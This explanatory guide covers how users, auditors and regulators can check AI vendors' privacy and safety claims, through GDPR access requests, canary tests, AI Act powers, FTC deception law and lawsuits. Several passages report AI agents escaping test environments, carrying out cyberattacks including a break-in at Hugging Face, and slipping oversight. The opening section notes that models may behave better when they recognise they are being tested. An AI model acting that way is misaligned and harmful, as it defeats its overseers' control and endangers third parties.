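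Trask and colleagues describe the process but don't report Gemini's score, so the pilot is evidence that such a test can be run, not that the model is safe. Even a signed score will be misleading if the questions miss a danger, or if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

The computing overhead was less than 5%, according to earlier measurements of this hardware. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. However, the pilot ran on a single GPU, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of protected machines next.

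## What users and regulators can demand by law

An outside auditor sees only what the vendor agrees to show. Courts and regulators can demand internal documents, server logs, stored data, source code and testimony under oath, and can penalize a vendor that refuses. Users have weaker legal powers, but in Europe these cover data stored on the vendor's own disks.

### Asking a vendor for personal data

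Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The first copy is free, and people don't have to give a reason. The company normally has one month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. The law also applies to vendors outside Europe that offer services to people there. People have similar rights in the UK and in California, where the deadline is 45 days.

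Many vendors have a download button for account data, but the download may contain little beyond saved conversations. A request to an AI vendor should ask for:

- prompts, responses and uploaded files, including any that the user deleted but the vendor still has
- telemetry and error reports
- results of automated safety checks on the user's conversations
- the purposes for which the vendor uses each kind of data, including training, and how long it keeps them
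- the names of the companies that received the data
- the dates on which staff looked at the data, and their reasons

Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice support the last two items. In *Österreichische Post*, the court held that a company must normally name the recipients of a person's data, not just describe them as "partners". In *Pankki S*, it held that people can learn when and why a company's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees. If a vendor keeps a complete record of access, a request can therefore test its promise that nobody reads users' prompts.

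The request should include any device identifiers the tester found in a network recording, because a vendor doesn't have to hand over records it can't connect to the person asking. If the account belongs to an employer, the vendor usually handles the data on the employer's behalf, so the request should go to the employer.

### Comparing the reply with canaries

Suppose a vendor promises to erase chats within 30 days after a user deletes them. Before sending the request, the tester plants four different canaries:

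| Location of the canary | Should the reply include it? | Meaning of the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| A saved chat | Yes | The reply is incomplete |
| A chat deleted 10 days before the request | Probably | The vendor erased it early, or didn't search data awaiting deletion |
| A chat deleted 40 days before the request | No | The vendor kept it past the deadline, so the tester should check the exceptions |
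| A project file the agent didn't need | No | The program uploaded the file and the vendor stored it |

The chat deleted 10 days earlier is the control. If the reply includes its canary but not the one from the chat deleted 40 days earlier, this is fairly good evidence that the vendor erases chats on schedule. If the reply includes neither canary, the vendor may have searched only the chats visible in the account.

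The tester should also ask when the vendor ran the search. A vendor that waits 25 days before searching could correctly find no trace of the control, because by then 35 days would have passed since the user deleted that chat.

Even the best reply is only as complete as the vendor's search, which might miss a backup or a separate log. A reply is also weak evidence about whether the vendor trained a model on the user's data, because a trained model has no per-user records to look up. But an incomplete reply can break the law, and it gives the tester a written statement that an authority can compare with the vendor's systems.

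### European authorities' power to inspect

Anyone who thinks a reply is wrong can complain to a data protection authority. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can audit a vendor, get access to all the personal data it needs and order the vendor to provide information. It can also enter the vendor's premises and examine its equipment, subject to national procedural rules. Unlike METR, which depends on Anthropic's consent for its access, the authority doesn't need the vendor's consent.

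An inspector could therefore check a deletion promise by searching the vendor's databases, logs and backups for chats that users deleted two months ago. If the vendor refuses access, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The authority can also order the vendor to erase data or stop using it.

A complaint may take a long time. When a vendor operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European office usually leads the case, and other authorities can object to its draft decision. Authorities can also act on outside research, as Spain's did with the findings on chatbot trackers.

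### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives authorities powers that apply even when no personal data is involved. Its strictest rules on records apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months and technical documentation for 10 years. Authorities can examine the training data, and can demand the source code if documents and tests have not shown whether the system complies.

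Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. As of early December 2026, the position is:

| Rule or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and provide it to the authorities on request | August 2, 2025; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |
| The European Commission can demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them | August 2, 2026 |
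| Logging, documentation and source code rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| The same rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission's power over general-purpose models is the most useful of these now. If a company's documents aren't enough to assess whether it is complying, the Commission can test the model and request access to it, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

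But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the Act's duties, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks. A false "no telemetry" label on a code editor would normally fall under data protection or consumer law. The postponed logging rules wouldn't help much either, because they apply to high-risk systems, and handling private files doesn't by itself make an ordinary chatbot or coding agent high-risk.

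### The US test for a deceptive claim

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Most federal cases about privacy promises rely on a law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead, either by what it states or by what it omits.
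2. Consumers who interpret it that way are acting reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove the vendor meant to deceive. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the vendor is responsible for the false one. So xAI could have a legal problem if most users would reasonably expect turning off "Improve the model" to stop uploads.

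Vendors also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which lawyers call substantiation. The FTC can therefore win without proving that a claim is false. Suppose a vendor advertises that its agent asks before at least 99% of purchases, and its only evidence is 50 trials in which the agent always asked. Those trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, so they don't support the claim, even if the true failure rate turns out to be 0.5%.

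The FTC can get evidence by issuing civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order companies to provide information for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC used this power on seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The study focused on children, but the questions also covered how the companies process users' inputs and whether they use or share personal information from conversations.

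### Alexa: deleted recordings and surviving transcripts

Amazon told users of its voice assistant Alexa that they could delete their voice recordings. In May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Amazon had deleted the audio but kept written transcripts in some of its databases. The department also alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

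Users couldn't have discovered from their own devices that Amazon kept copies of Alexa transcripts after they deleted the recordings. Some of the evidence came from Amazon's reply to a 2019 question from Senator Chris Coons. The company said that deleting a recording removed the transcript from Alexa's main storage, but that it was still working to remove copies from other systems. A user might also have exposed the transcripts by saying a distinctive phrase (a canary) to Alexa and later filing an access request for their data, provided Amazon searched those other systems.

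Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, or about $31 for each child's profile. It also had to delete inactive child accounts, along with certain recordings and location data, and couldn't use the deleted data to improve its products. The penalty was possible because the case included alleged violations of a children's privacy rule. Under the general law on deception, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense.

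Deleting stored data doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC therefore required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept after people deactivated their accounts.

### Workado: 98% accuracy, or 53%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text, but in testing it was only about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text.

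Those percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The 53% covers only AI-written texts, so it doesn't show how often the tool wrongly labeled human writing as AI-written. Still, the tool would miss about 47 out of 100 AI-written blog posts, far more than customers would have expected.

The FTC could learn about the tool's weaknesses from public information. Workado used a model that others had built, which it got from the public repository Hugging Face, as CyberScoop reports. The developers had trained the model on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado never tested it on the marketing text its customers typically submitted. The company relied on results that the developers had published online, which the FTC then used as evidence against it.

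A customer could have found the problem in an afternoon by generating 20 blog posts with a chatbot and submitting them to the tool. If the tool were right 98% of the time on such texts, the chance of three or more mistakes would be under 1%. At 53% accuracy, the customer would expect about nine mistakes.

The FTC's final order, approved by three votes to none, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report in each of the next few years. The order contains no fine, but it lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado more than $50,000. The proposed version also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. That would help users most, because they could judge the evidence themselves.

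Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations after a trial.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

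On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, but the details come from one unnamed person quoted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

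In a deception case, marketing materials show what the company promised, and incident records show what happened. If the two conflict, internal documents can show whether the company knew about the problem when it made the promise. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the company knew, but evidence that it did would strengthen the case.

The FTC uses the demands to gather evidence, and they don't mean it has concluded that either company did anything wrong. It may never publish most of what it receives, so users may learn little unless it brings a case.

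### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state alleges that these statements "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" because OpenAI didn't follow its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

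The first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair conduct as well as misleading claims, and a public nuisance law, which doesn't require a false statement. The state could therefore fail to prove that OpenAI misled anyone and still argue that the company's testing endangered the public. The page doesn't cite California's separate False Advertising Law.

The complaint also shows how much a subpoena can reveal and how a company can limit what it discloses. The state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers have only the state's summary of this admission. According to the state, OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. A regulator can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that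 takes time.

All of this is one side's account, and no court has decided whether it is true. A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. No court has decided whether those allegations are true either.

### How a court order suspended a deletion promise

Legal powers can also suspend a privacy promise. For example, the copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers suspended OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

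The publishers raised OpenAI's deletion of logs in January 2025 because they wanted to search the logs for copies of their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' choices and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. Wang's May 13 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) therefore required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

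OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The court later ended the duty for most new data, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* treats users differently:

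| Data | While the order applied | After September 26, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro and Team chats, and most developers' data | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | Normal deletion resumed for new data, but OpenAI keeps what it had already set aside |
| The same data, if the request came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | OpenAI no longer has to keep it |
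| Accounts linked to almost 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | OpenAI continues to preserve new data, wherever the user is |
| Enterprise and Edu chats, and data under zero-retention agreements | Exempt | Exempt |

The European exception depends on where the request came from, not on the user's nationality or place of residence. If a German tourist used ChatGPT in New York that July and deleted the chat, OpenAI may still have it.

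OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025, although the order dates from May 13. The data probably starts earlier because of the 30-day delay in removing deleted chats. A chat that a user deleted on April 20 could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived, so it might have been preserved. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

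The publishers also obtained other conversations. They had first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on January 5, 2026, the district court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI complied. It had earlier said that the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so these weren't the deleted chats it had set aside. OpenAI limits how the publishers can copy or print the conversations, but removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because people often describe themselves in their chats.

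A user who made an access request in the summer of 2025 should have learned that OpenAI still had a chat they had deleted, since data kept for a lawsuit is still personal data. Customers with zero-retention agreements were better protected because OpenAI hadn't stored their prompts and so had none to preserve.
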